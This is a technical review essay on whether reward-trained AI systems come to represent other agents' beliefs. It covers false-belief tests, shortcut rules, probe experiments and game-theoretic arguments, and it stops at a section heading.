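# Modelling other agents' beliefs and training for performance: what learned systems represent about others

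## What it means to model another agent's beliefs, and what standard training rewards

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to others and use them to predict what they will do. Premack and Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, when they asked whether a chimpanzee had this ability. Developmental psychologists then asked the same question about children, and AI researchers now ask it about learning systems such as game-playing agents, robots and language models. Most of these systems learn by improving a score on some task, and that score seldom depends directly on what anyone else thinks.

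The best-known test of theory of mind is a short puppet play. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the watching child where she will look for it. The right answer is the basket, so a child who answers from his or her own knowledge of where the marble is gets it wrong. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, gave this test to autistic children, with typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome as comparison groups. Typically developing children pass at about four, according to the review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*. Autistic children tended to report their own belief instead, often with other cognitive abilities intact, though later work has challenged the link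 between autism and theory of mind. Machines can show the same dissociation, reasoning well about where things are but failing a question about where someone else believes them to be.

Sally's belief is what she takes to be true, which may be false and may differ from what the observer knows. A false-belief test is any test whose right answer depends on what a mistaken agent believes and not on the facts. Perspective-taking has a less settled meaning. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) uses it as a synonym for theory of mind. The narrower sense of working out what another agent can see or know from its position is more useful for sorting evidence. In this sense, working out that Sally could not see the marble move is perspective-taking, while concluding that she still thinks it is in the basket takes a further step.

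### Believing, seeing, wanting and being able

A system might represent at least four things about another agent, and studies of one often serve as evidence about another.

The Sally–Anne test measures whether someone can work out what another agent believes. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) studied perception instead, testing whether agents that learn from reward, with only a partial view of their surroundings, come to infer what others see. Children acquire these abilities at different ages. Three-year-olds who hear about one character touching a closed box and another looking inside can say which of them knows the contents, about a year before most children pass the Sally–Anne test.

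Mirsky, Taylor and Yeoh give an example of modelling what an agent wants in a paper for *ToM4AI 2025*, workshop proceedings edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). A "leader" in a small grid world is either hungry or thirsty and heads for food or water. A "follower" watches the leader's moves and tries to bring what it needs. Agents can also differ in what they can do. In the game Level-Based Foraging, each player's level limits which food items it can collect. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) treats such levels as hidden facts that a coordinator has to infer about its teammates.

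Of what Sally sees, wants, can do and believes, only her beliefs can be false about the world. Her view of the room may be incomplete, her wish for the marble may be unwise and her arms may be too short to reach a shelf, but the marble's location can't make any of these false. An observer can be wrong about all four, but false beliefs change what it has to store. As long as Sally's beliefs match the facts, the observer can predict both the marble and Sally from one record of where the marble is. Once she is mistaken, it needs a second record that disagrees with the first.

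*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) distinguishes beliefs from desires statistically, in a way that applies even to a network with unlabelled parts. A belief is a component of an agent's internal state that depends strongly on what the agent has observed. A desire is a component that is independent of those observations but can still be used to predict much about the agent's actions.

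### What the training objective contains

In supervised learning, a system receives examples with correct labels, such as photographs labelled with the names of the objects they show. Training adjusts the system's internal numbers, called parameters, so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Other people's beliefs matter to this process only if the labels include them or if they help to predict the labels. Language models learn by a similar method, in which the label is the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text that a person has written.

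Reinforcement learning has no labels. An agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed. Training searches for the policy with the highest value of

J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r_t ]

Here π is the policy and J(π) is its overall score. The index t counts time steps from zero, and r_t is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. Σ adds up the discounted rewards over all steps. E averages over everything left to chance, including randomness in the environment, the agent's own random choices and whatever other agents do.

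No term in this expression refers to anyone's beliefs, so two policies with equal J count as equally good even if one tracks what a partner thinks and the other follows a memorised routine. Beliefs can still affect J indirectly, because they change how other agents act and those actions change r_t. Suppose an agent earns a point in each episode for waiting beside the container where Sally will look. If Sally always sees the marble move, the rule "go to the marble" earns every point. If the marble moves behind her back in one episode out of a hundred, the rule loses one point in a hundred, and that loss is the only pressure on training to find a better rule. Rules like this, which earn the score without the reasoning the task was meant to require, are called shortcuts.

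Acting on a model of other agents can lower a system's score. Beaumaster and Schrater measure a coordinator on a scale where 0 is the score of a passive policy that uses no beliefs about teammates and 1 is the score of the same coordinator with true beliefs. Let a be the share of its inferences that are right, and let a wrong inference contribute ℓ for every 1 that a right one contributes. If the contributions add up, the benefit is a + (1 − a)ℓ. When ℓ is negative, the benefit is negative whenever a is below |ℓ| / (1 + |ℓ|). The coordinator therefore needs 50% accuracy to break even if a wrong action does as much harm as a right one does good, and 75% if it does three times as much harm. Beaumaster and Schrater are concerned with whether to deploy such a system rather than how it learns, but if the same arithmetic holds during training, a learner whose guesses about its teammates are still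 poor would score better by ignoring them.

### Where other agents figure in training

Other agents may be absent altogether. A network that sorts photographs, or an agent alone in a maze, has nobody to model during training.

Other agents may also be treated as part of the environment. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines the agent as the decision-making entity alone and counts everything outside it, including other agents, as environment. Under this convention, an opponent who changes strategy in response to the agent's past moves is the same kind of object as a jammed door that opens only on the nth attempt, an example the paper gives. Independent Q-learning, a common method in which each agent learns separately how much reward to expect from each action, follows this convention. Mirsky, Taylor and Yeoh wrote in 2025 that most multi-agent methods still do so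 because it simplifies learning. This is a practitioners' description of the field and not a count, but the convention is widespread.

Finally, a method may treat others as separate agents with internal states to estimate. Mirsky, Taylor and Yeoh propose this for their follower, which would first predict the leader's goal from its movements and then use the prediction as an input to its own policy. The proposal covers only the leader's goals, and both agents observe the full state of the world, so the leader can never be mistaken about where the food is. Leroy-Stone (2026), in *Latent Theory of Mind in World Models for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposes splitting an agent's internal summary of its situation into one part for the environment and one for the teammate. The "beliefs" in that design are the learner's own estimates of how its partner behaves, not estimates of what the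 partner believes, though the two are commonly confused. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes that methods for modelling other agents have traditionally dealt with their outward actions and largely ignored their mental states.

Training is single-agent when other agents are absent or treated as part of the environment, and multi-agent when they act and affect the learner's reward. An independent Q-learner among other agents fits both descriptions, because it runs a single-agent algorithm in a multi-agent environment. It is an open question whether the algorithm or the environment matters more for what the Q-learner learns.

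### The claim, and three answers to it

The claim under examination is that training for performance produces whatever internal machinery improves the score. On this view, a system trained without other agents has nothing to learn about them, and a system trained among them learns to exploit them as regularities in its environment. Either system can therefore become extremely good at its task without representing what another agent believes as distinct from its own picture of the world, and more training on the same objective will not produce such a representation.

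Several papers support parts of this. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers have viewed intelligence "solipsistically", as a property of single agents without social context. The review of preference learning reports that preschool children do better on theory-of-mind tasks when they have siblings at home or when their parents often talk about mental states. It concludes that AI researchers should consider how artificial and isolated learning settings affect their systems. *Mind the gap* (2022) compares theory of mind with vision, where four things helped deep learning advance, including training data directly relevant to biological vision and a training objective similar to its own.

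Humans develop theory of mind over years of varied interaction. From this, Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, infers that any approach with a traditional "one-off" training phase is more or less doomed. That inference seems too quick, because how children acquire an ability is evidence about what suffices to produce it, but much weaker evidence about what a machine with very different data would need.

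One reply is that multi-agent environments produce belief models unaided. Silver and colleagues argue that an agent that can anticipate and influence others will usually collect more reward, so an environment that requires social intelligence will produce it in any agent that maximises reward. In their example, a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger ends up bluffing about where it has cached its nuts, which works by giving a rival a false belief. But their argument covers only abilities that the environment repeatedly requires, and they don't guarantee how fast or how fully an ability will emerge. Board games show why this condition matters. Silver and colleagues cite AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go, chess and shogi by maximising wins, as evidence that reward yields broad abilities. Van der Meulen and colleagues note that people thought chess and Go depended heavily on theory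 of mind, yet programs mastered them without any explicit form of it. Both readings fit the facts, because every piece in these games is in view and neither player can hold a false belief about the position.

The opposite reply accepts most of the claim and concludes that engineers must build belief models into their systems. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) want systems that explicitly represent a human partner's goals, limits and possibly false beliefs. They contrast this with leaving such representations as "emergent and potentially brittle properties" of systems trained for other ends. Van der Meulen and colleagues are wary of the usual approach, a single theory-of-mind module, because theory of mind in humans seems to draw on many processes spread across the brain.

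A third position is that learning to predict human text already teaches a system to model beliefs, because the writers' beliefs shaped what they wrote. Andreas asks what should follow the words "the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". A good prediction requires some guess at what else a person with this false and rare belief would believe. He claims only that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect what the models write. If he is right, the claim about performance training is false for next-word prediction, even though that objective seems to have the least to do with other agents.

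### Probes and interventions

Researchers often cannot tell from behaviour alone which of these answers is right. Van der Meulen and colleagues give the example of opening a door for a coworker, which looks the same to an onlooker whether you worked out what the coworker wants or acted out of habit. Researchers who want to know the mechanism therefore look inside the network.

The basic tool is the probe, a small classifier that tests whether a fact can be read from a network's internal activity. A researcher runs the trained network on many examples, records the activity at some point inside it, and trains the probe to predict the fact from that activity. The researcher then tests the probe on new examples. A stronger test is an intervention, in which the researcher changes the internal activity directly and checks whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted.

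Andreas used both in a toy experiment based on an imagined encyclopaedia with equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 documents of ten propositions each, unlabelled by author type, and trained a small language model on them. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, identified the author type of new documents with 98% accuracy, compared with about a third for guessing. He then set the model's starting state to the average state for A-type documents. The model produced A-type text 89% of the time, compared with 31% without this change.

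The 98% alone would not have shown that the model used the information, because a network's activity preserves information about its input, some of which does not affect the output. For example, the activity of a network reading the Sally–Anne story may preserve both the marble's first location and the fact that Sally left the room. A sufficiently powerful probe could combine the two to recover her belief even though the network never does. Restricting the probe to a weighted sum reduces this risk, as does running the same probe on the raw input or an untrained network to see how much it can recover without any learning by the network. The choice of examples also matters, because if Sally is never mistaken in them, a probe that reads off the marble's true location will score perfectly on "Sally's belief".

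Andreas's intervention supplies the missing causal evidence, but only for a particular kind of belief. The authors in his toy world hold fixed sets of propositions and never miss an event, and nothing in that world makes a proposition true or false. Showing the same for Sally would require an intervention on the activity that seems to encode her belief. It would have to change the network's prediction of where she looks without changing its answer about where the marble is. If both answers changed, the intervention would probably have altered the network's record of the marble. Even if only the prediction changed, the result would need careful interpretation, because an artificial change can push a network into states that never arise in normal use.

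## Theory: when maximising reward requires a model of someone else's beliefs

Probes and interventions require a trained network, but we can derive some of what a policy must track from the task alone. The derivation starts with how other agents appear in a learner's problem.

### Co-players as part of the environment

Suppose a learner shares its environment with co-players whose policies do not change. Let s be the state of the world, a the learner's action and b the co-players' actions. The next state s′ depends on all three, with probability P(s′ | s, a, b), and so does the learner's reward r(s, a, b). If σ(b | s) is the probability that the co-players choose b in state s, the learner can average over their choices, as Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, do:

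P_σ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

r_σ(s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) r(s, a, b)

The results are ordinary transition probabilities and rewards for a single agent, so a standard single-agent algorithm can find the best response to these co-players without representing them as agents.

These formulas assume that the co-players act on the state s, which the learner also sees. Sally acts on what she has seen, and the learner may not know what that was. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, deal with this by enlarging the state. The new state is a pair (s, h), where h records everything the co-players have done and observed so far. Its transition probability is a product of three familiar quantities:

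Pr(s′, h′ | s, h, a) = π(b | h) · T(s′ | s, a, b) · O(o | a, b, s′)

The co-players choose b based on their own record h, the world moves to s′, and they observe o. They then add b and o to h, which gives their new record h′. Sally works out her belief about the marble from her record, so that belief is part of the hidden state, just as a face-down card would be. The learner faces a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard single-agent problem in which the agent has only indirect evidence about the state. It can act optimally by keeping a probability distribution over the pairs (s, h), which covers both where the marble is and what Sally has seen.

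This construction covers almost any co-player, including one that is itself learning, because a learning rule also turns past experience into actions. But it requires modelling the co-player in far more detail than is practical. Oliehoek and colleagues compare it to carrying a table with someone while reasoning about the inner workings of their brain and the sequence of images they perceive. Most of their paper is about what a learner can leave out without losing reward. In their example, a waiter may need to know how long a dish will take but not how the cook prepares it.

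### When a policy has to track a belief

A distribution over everything Sally might have seen is enough for optimal behaviour. Whether a good policy needs anything of the kind is a separate matter. Let h₁ and h₂ now be two histories of the learner, meaning records of all it has seen and done. They agree on where everything is, but in h₁ Sally was watching when the marble moved and in h₂ she wasn't. Write Q(h, a) for the expected future reward from taking action a after history h and acting as well as possible afterwards, and Q*(h) for the value of the best action. If the histories occur with probabilities p₁ and p₂, a policy that treats them alike loses at least

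L = min over a of { p₁ [Q*(h₁) − Q(h₁, a)] + p₂ [Q*(h₂) − Q(h₂, a)] }

Neither bracket can be negative, so L is zero exactly when one action is best after both histories. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the loss of a random choice is an average of the losses of the actions it mixes. A reward-maximising policy therefore has to track a co-player's belief only if there are two histories that differ just in that belief and no single action is best after both. If the best actions are the same now but differ three steps later, the policy has to keep track of which history occurred until then.

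Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a quantitative relative of this condition for agents that bet on what they will observe. Take two histories with the same latest observation, and a bet that wins with probability at least ½ + γ after one of them and at most ½ − γ after the other. An agent whose memory is identical after both has to bet the same way, so its probabilities of betting wrongly add up to 1 across the pair. Let q be how often the evaluation produces such a pair, with such a bet, that the agent's memory merges. The agent's average regret, which is its shortfall as a fraction of the best achievable success rate, is then at least

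q · 2γ / (1 + 2γ)

If γ = 0.4, the bet wins 90% of the time after one history and 10% after the other. With q = 0.1, the agent then loses at least 4.4% of the reward it could have earned. Nayebi doesn't discuss other agents, so applying the theorem to Sally's beliefs is an inference. It is a small one, because the enlarged state makes her part of an ordinary partially observable problem, and "she will walk to the basket" is an event the learner can bet on.

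Engineers have also used this reasoning to simplify models of other minds. In *Minimal Mental Models*, Pynadath and Marsella (2007) simulated a school bully deciding whether to pick on a victim, given what he thought the teacher would do. The bully started with 66 candidate models of the teacher, which differed in how much she cared about each of three pupils. She had 2,401 possible punishment policies. Once the program had merged the models that led the teacher to behave identically, 58 of the 66 types of bully they tested needed only five models and the other eight needed four. Their second method also merges models that predict different behaviour if the difference doesn't affect the bully's expected reward. They allow for rewards that depend directly on someone else's mental state, as when a teacher would rather be liked than feared even if her pupils obey her either way, but training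 rewards rarely have that form.

In *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, Zeng and Doshi (2014) apply the same fact to multi-step planning problems. Keeping one representative from each group of models that predict the same behaviour preserves the optimal solution. Merging models that prescribe the same action only at the current step is in general an approximation, because their later actions may differ.

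Reward favours tracking the belief only if the condition holds. Even then, the policy only has to tell the two histories apart, and it can do so using anything in them that happens to coincide with the belief.

### The two boxes

A partner watches someone put an object in box A and then leaves the room. In 10% of training episodes, someone moves the object to box B while she is away. When she returns, she goes to the box where she believes the object is. The learner has watched everything, and it earns a reward of 1 for waiting at the box she goes to and 0 for waiting at the other.

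The learner might acquire one of three rules: go to where the object is, go to where the partner believes it is, or go to where it was when she left. The test changes the situation so that the object always moves and the partner watches through a window half the time.

| Rule | Training | Test | Training with the window added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to where the object is | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Go to where she believes it is | 1 | 1 | 1 |
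| Go to where it was when she left | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

Training penalises the first rule, which ignores the partner, but can't distinguish between the other two. In this training set the partner always believes that the object is in A, so even the constant rule "wait at A" earns the maximum reward.

Varying the starting box would eliminate the constant rule and satisfy the condition. An object now in B may have been there all along, in which case the learner should wait at B, or it may have arrived after she left, in which case the learner should wait at A. But the shortcut would still earn 1, because in every episode she would still believe the object is where it was when she left.

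In the last column, she also watches through the window in half of the training episodes, and the object still moves in 10% of them. The shortcut fails whenever the object moves in front of her, so only the belief rule earns 1. The gap of 0.05 equals L because the "moved and seen" and "moved and unseen" histories each occur 5% of the time. More generally, if the object moves with probability m and she watches with probability w, the shortcut earns 1 − mw. With m = 0.1 and w = 0.02, it earns 0.998, and noise in training could easily hide the shortfall of 0.002.

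Even under the improved training, a policy can earn 1 in every column without estimating her belief, by following the rule "if she is at the window, go to where the object is, and otherwise go to where it was when she left". This rule fails only when she learns of the move some other way, such as through a phone call from a colleague. A policy that estimated her belief would also have to learn that phone calls inform people, but it could use that fact to update the estimate it already relied on, whereas the rule would need a new clause for every new way she could find out.

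### Reward as the only pressure

Aru and colleagues make the general version of this argument in *Mind the gap*. Researchers can train a system to play Go by training it on Go, but they can't train theory of mind directly because no task unequivocally requires it. They choose tasks that people would solve by thinking about other minds. The agent is trained only to maximise reward, so it may learn a shortcut instead.

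Aru and colleagues go through several types of experiment and name a possible shortcut for each. An agent that watches a simulated false-belief test might predict movements from positions and distances. In repeated games of cooperation and betrayal, tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, scores well with no model of the opponent. When three agents have to cover three landmarks, the starting layout may determine which agent goes to which landmark. Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints, also has statistical regularities that an agent could exploit. A shortcut might also work in a task where a subordinate agent avoids food that a dominant one can see. They say they have not shown that the agents used any of these shortcuts. Their argument shows that a high score is possible with a shortcut, so the score does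 not prove that an agent has theory of mind, but this is not evidence that the agent lacks it.

They propose training agents in open-ended environments, with an unbounded range of tasks or no set task, because children don't acquire theory of mind by taking the Sally–Anne test repeatedly. Their example is XLand, a large virtual world with tasks ranging from fully cooperative to fully competitive, though they note that nobody knows whether its agents learned anything like theory of mind. They also doubt that a rich environment is enough. Human infants are born with a tendency to attend to faces, speech, hands, eyes and gaze direction, and the adult brain has regions that respond selectively when people think about other minds, so machines may need similar built-in biases.

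The two-box example supports the first premise. Which full-scoring rule the learner acquires depends on the existing tendencies of the network and the training method. A tendency towards simple rules would favour "wait at A".

Once the window is part of training, a policy can get full marks only by separating the episodes in which she saw the move from those in which she didn't, so the task requires information about what she knows. But no score can distinguish the patched window rule from an estimate of her belief. Aru and colleagues are therefore right that no task unequivocally requires theory of mind as a mechanism, but they are too pessimistic if they mean that tasks don't constrain what a policy keeps track of.

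Open-endedness helps in the example because each new way of finding things out adds a clause to the patched rule. Estimating her belief then becomes the simpler solution, though not an inevitable one, since a large network has room for many clauses. Biases also matter because they affect what data the learner gets. A learner with a narrow field of view that never looks at the window cannot tell the two kinds of episode apart, and a built-in interest in eyes would supply the missing data.

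None of this predicts which environments will produce theory of mind in practice. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2026) write in *Theory of Mind and Optimistic Beliefs Emerge in a Sequential Dilemma* that researchers don't yet understand what conditions encourage agents to acquire and prefer it. In their model, the ability to reason about others evolves together with a bias towards optimistic beliefs, so selection for reward need not favour accuracy.

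### Opponents and strangers

For one important class of tasks, a learner can do without a model of the particular agent it faces. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Let μ be the first player's policy, ν the second's, and R(μ, ν) the payoff to the first. The minimax theorem, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out in this notation, establishes that

max_μ min_ν E[R(μ, ν)] = min_ν max_μ E[R(μ, ν)]

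The common number is the value of the game, v. In a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy alone, the first player's policy μ* satisfies E[R(μ*, ν)] ≥ v for every ν. The inequality holds whatever the opponent's skill or beliefs, so a player who uses μ* needs no information about the opponent to guarantee an expected reward of at least v.

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy μ* plays each move a third of the time and breaks even on average against anyone. This includes an opponent who always plays rock, whom a player could beat every round by always playing paper. A player who suspects that the opponent is naive therefore seems to have to abandon equilibrium to take advantage of it, a puzzle that *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) traces to Ellsberg's "reluctant duelist" of 1956. Abandoning equilibrium requires a guess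 about the opponent, and a player who wrongly settles on paper can lose to scissors.

The equilibrium argument also applies to games with hidden information, unlike the earlier explanation that chess and Go programs need no theory of mind because every piece is in view. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents one learning algorithm for games with and without hidden information, describes an equilibrium strategy as "perfect defence" and notes that it can also win when opponents make mistakes. A poker program still has to weigh which cards its opponent might hold, but it can do this by assuming an equilibrium opponent instead of studying its actual one. Strong play in two-player zero-sum games is therefore poor evidence that a system models any particular opponent.

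The guarantee requires exactly two players with opposed interests. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) explains that being zero-sum is not enough, because any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if one adds a dummy player whose payoff cancels the other two players' payoffs.

In a cooperative game, an equilibrium strategy can fail if the partner is playing a different equilibrium. Suppose two strangers each choose box A or box B, and both earn 1 if they choose the same one. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B, but if one follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, they earn nothing. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, players can safely combine strategies from different equilibria. The safest policy in the box game is to toss a coin, which earns 0.5 on average with any partner.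 Someone who knows the partner's habits earns 1, so a model of this partner is worth an extra 0.5 on average.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) makes the same point by treating the other agents' policies as a hidden variable. Past interaction is then evidence about the partner's policy, even if it reveals nothing more about the state of the world. But the learner only needs to infer a habit here. A partner may always choose A out of superstition or good reasoning, and the learner earns the same reward either way. The partner's beliefs matter only when her choice depends on something she saw or missed, as when she comes back to look for an object.

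### What the world-model theorem proves

The argument so far has concerned single distinctions that a policy has to make. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a much stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. They define a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, meaning how likely each state is to follow a given state and action.

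They assume an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, whose probabilities don't change over time. The agent sees the full state, chooses its actions deterministically and accepts goals made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of that kind, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Under these assumptions, anyone who can query the agent's policy can reconstruct each transition probability P with an error of at most

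√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof estimates probabilities from the agent's choices. If a maintenance robot can either repair a machine or fetch an engineer, its first action shows which is more likely to work. To estimate the probability P that an action leads to a particular state, the proof has the agent choose between outcomes such as "this action leads to that state at most k times in the next n attempts" and "more than k times". As k rises, a competent agent switches from the second option to the first, and the value of k at which it switches gives an estimate of P. For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 when n = 51 and 0.01 when n = 5,001.

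Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem, which shows that their first result does not extend to short-sighted agents, those that are optimal only for goals they have to reach immediately after their first action. For any given transition, they construct such an agent whose policy is optimal whatever the transition's true probability, so that probability cannot be inferred from the agent's behaviour. A single choice shows at most which option is better, and the exact odds matter only over long sequences of attempts. The learner in the two-box game is close to the short-sighted case because it makes one choice and collects its reward. The condition derived above can force it to distinguish two histories, but nothing forces it to have a general model of how people form beliefs.

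Long-sighted agents can also remain ignorant of rare events. For a transition with probability 0.01 and n = 51, the permitted error is about 0.02, so the agent need not have learned that the transition ever happens. That matters here because false beliefs are rare in many environments.

Two later papers relax the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that randomise their actions and see only part of the state, provided δ is below ½. Cifuentes points out, however, that the goals still refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell. If the goals refer to the agent's observations, an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying world. Nayebi requires good performance only on average, and shows that under partial observability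 simple bets reveal which outcome is more likely but not, in general, how likely it is.

None of these papers proves anything about other agents' beliefs. One can infer an extension by treating a partner's record of experience as part of the state, as Oliehoek and colleagues do. An agent that could reliably achieve long sequences of goals such as "make her think the object is in A, then in B, then in A again" would, on this reasoning, have a policy that encoded how her experience changes her mind. The inference faces several obstacles:

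- A full record of experience only ever grows, so the partner never returns to an earlier state. The theorem's requirement that every state be reachable from every other would hold only for some compressed version, such as "thinks A" and "thinks B".
- If she is learning, her responses change over time unless the compressed state also includes everything she has learned.
- Ordinary training goals concern what the learner gets or sees. They seldom refer to her state of mind, and that is exactly the kind of goal for which Cifuentes shows that knowledge of the hidden state may be unnecessary.

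Richens and colleagues are more optimistic, suggesting that simple navigation goals in a single-agent environment could explain the emergence of many human abilities, including social cognition, without appealing to social complexity. Their theorem doesn't support a claim that broad. It recovers only the transitions of the environment in which the agent is competent, and an accurate model of an empty maze includes no other agents. At most, training alone might give an agent predictive machinery that later helps it model people.

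### Agents that predict each other

All of these results hold the co-players' policies fixed. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, argue that the standard theory fails at this assumption. Their first objection is that ordinary reinforcement learning is retrospective, adjusting a policy to do well on past data while the other agents are changing. The enlarged state can in principle represent a partner who learns, so this criticism applies more to common algorithms than to what the mathematics can express.

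Their second objection is to "decoupled agency", the convention that an agent's policy stands outside the world it predicts. Suppose the partner in the two-box game also earns 1 for a meeting, and so goes wherever she expects the learner to wait. To predict where she will go, the learner now has to predict her prediction of it, which depends on what she thinks it predicts about her, and so on without end. Some existing methods account for how an agent's actions will influence a co-player's learning, but Meulemans and colleagues argue that these often assume the co-player isn't doing the same. Their alternative is an embedded agent, which treats itself as part of the world and predicts its own actions along with everything else.

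Such an agent keeps a set of hypotheses about the whole universe, itself included, and updates their probabilities as evidence arrives. Its predictions will converge on the truth if the set has a "grain of truth", meaning that it includes the agent's actual universe with a prior probability above zero. This condition is easy to meet for an agent alone with a fair or loaded coin, but very hard to meet among agents that learn about each other. Suppose two players each assume that the other either always picks A or always picks B. Because each adjusts to the other, neither always picks the same option, and the truth lies outside both sets. Adding the hypothesis that the other player adjusts in this particular way may not help, because a player who considers it will behave in some further way that the other has not considered.

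Meulemans and colleagues meet this requirement with a set that includes every computable universe, with more weight on simpler ones. They also use a mathematical device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. The resulting agents predict each other consistently, which they call infinite-order theory of mind. This is an existence proof for an idealised agent that no real computer could run exactly. A neural network trained on a finite sample of partners may not be able to represent its next partner.

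The idealised agents also use themselves as evidence about others, on the principle that similar agents behave similarly in similar situations. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Classical game theory recommends betrayal, but two identical copies can use this principle to cooperate. The principle works well for copies because they face the same situation, but Sally, unlike the observer, did not see the marble move. An observer that predicts her behaviour by asking what it would do itself will wrongly expect her to look in the box, unless it first works out what she missed.

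## Experiments: what reward-trained agents encode about the agents around them

We can work out from a task alone which distinctions a policy must make to earn full reward. A trained network may make fewer distinctions than that, and it may also encode information the task doesn't require. To find out what a network encodes about other agents, researchers train it on reward alone, with no part of the network and no term in the objective devoted to other agents, and then train probes on its internal activity. Two of the experiments below date from 2018 and 2020 and used small networks in very simple worlds, but later work faces the same problems of interpretation.

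### Three agents and three landmarks

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) used a game in which three agents move around a flat space with three landmarks. The agents get the most reward when each landmark has an agent close by, and they lose reward for collisions. They can't send messages, so they have to use their movements to settle who goes where.

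At every step an agent receives 14 numbers: its own velocity and position, and the relative positions of the landmarks and of its two teammates. A network with two hidden layers of 128 units turns these into an acceleration. After training the agents for 100,000 episodes, Matiisen and colleagues recorded 4,000 more. They then trained linear probes on one agent's internal activity to predict which landmark a teammate would be covering at the end of the 25-step episode.

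The probes were right 50–70% of the time on the first hidden layer, compared with 33% for guessing. They did worse on the raw 14 numbers and on the second hidden layer, which presumably has more to do with the agent's own next move. They were at chance on the network's output.

The probes predict where an agent's teammates will end up. This supports a narrower claim than the one Matiisen and colleagues make, that the agents learned to model each other's intentions, at least in a rudimentary way. An agent's input contains its teammates' positions but not their velocities, and its network has no memory, so it can't tell which way a teammate is heading. The teammates have no memory either, so they can't be carrying a plan from one step to the next. The probes beat chance even at the first step, when the only clues are the starting layout and any habits the teammates have. That fits the shortcut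 Aru and colleagues later suggested for this game, in which the layout determines who goes where.

The comparison with the raw input is also weaker evidence than it looks. Finding the landmark closest to a teammate requires comparing distances, and a linear probe can't compute distances because it only takes weighted sums of the coordinates. A hidden layer transforms its inputs nonlinearly, so even one with random weights might make the answer easier for a linear probe to find. An untrained network would have been the natural control, but Matiisen and colleagues compared the hidden layers only with the input, the output and random noise.

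### The Sheldon test

The 50–70% figure comes from a modified version of the training. Under the standard algorithm, MADDPG, the agents developed favourite landmarks. In one run, agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three, so a probe could predict agent 3's target almost perfectly by always giving the same answer.

To see how much these habits mattered, Matiisen and colleagues paired each trained agent with two "Sheldons", simple agents that always go straight to their own fixed landmark. The trained agent only has to go to the remaining one. The table gives the percentage of episodes from that same run in which the team covered all three landmarks.

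| Landmark left free | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark 1 | 65% | 28% | 5% |
| Landmark 2 | 42% | 75% | 2% |
| Landmark 3 | 3% | 2% | 78% |

The team succeeded in 48% of episodes when agents played with their usual teammates. An agent playing with Sheldons did better than that when its favourite landmark was free, because the Sheldons were so dependable. It nearly always failed when only its least favourite was free, although the two occupied landmarks were visible. The other training runs showed a similar pattern.

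These agents had little to gain from predicting their teammates' actions. If agent 3 always takes landmark 3, its best action is the same whatever the other two are about to do. Matiisen and colleagues then shuffled the order of the agents at the start of each episode, which changed where each teammate's data appeared in the input, so that no agent could rely on fixed assumptions about the others. Shuffled agents did about equally well with Sheldons and with each other. Giving all three agents the same network also improved their performance with Sheldons, but made them much worse at working together. Training several versions of each agent, as the inventors of MADDPG had proposed, improved teamwork, but the agents still did not perform equally well with Sheldons and with each other.

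The 50–70% figure comes from different agents than the ones that failed the Sheldon test, so the two results together don't show that agents encode their teammates' goals and then fail to act on them. The shuffled agents did adapt to Sheldons, but the rule "go to the landmark that nobody is near" would be enough for that.

### Food that a dominant agent can see

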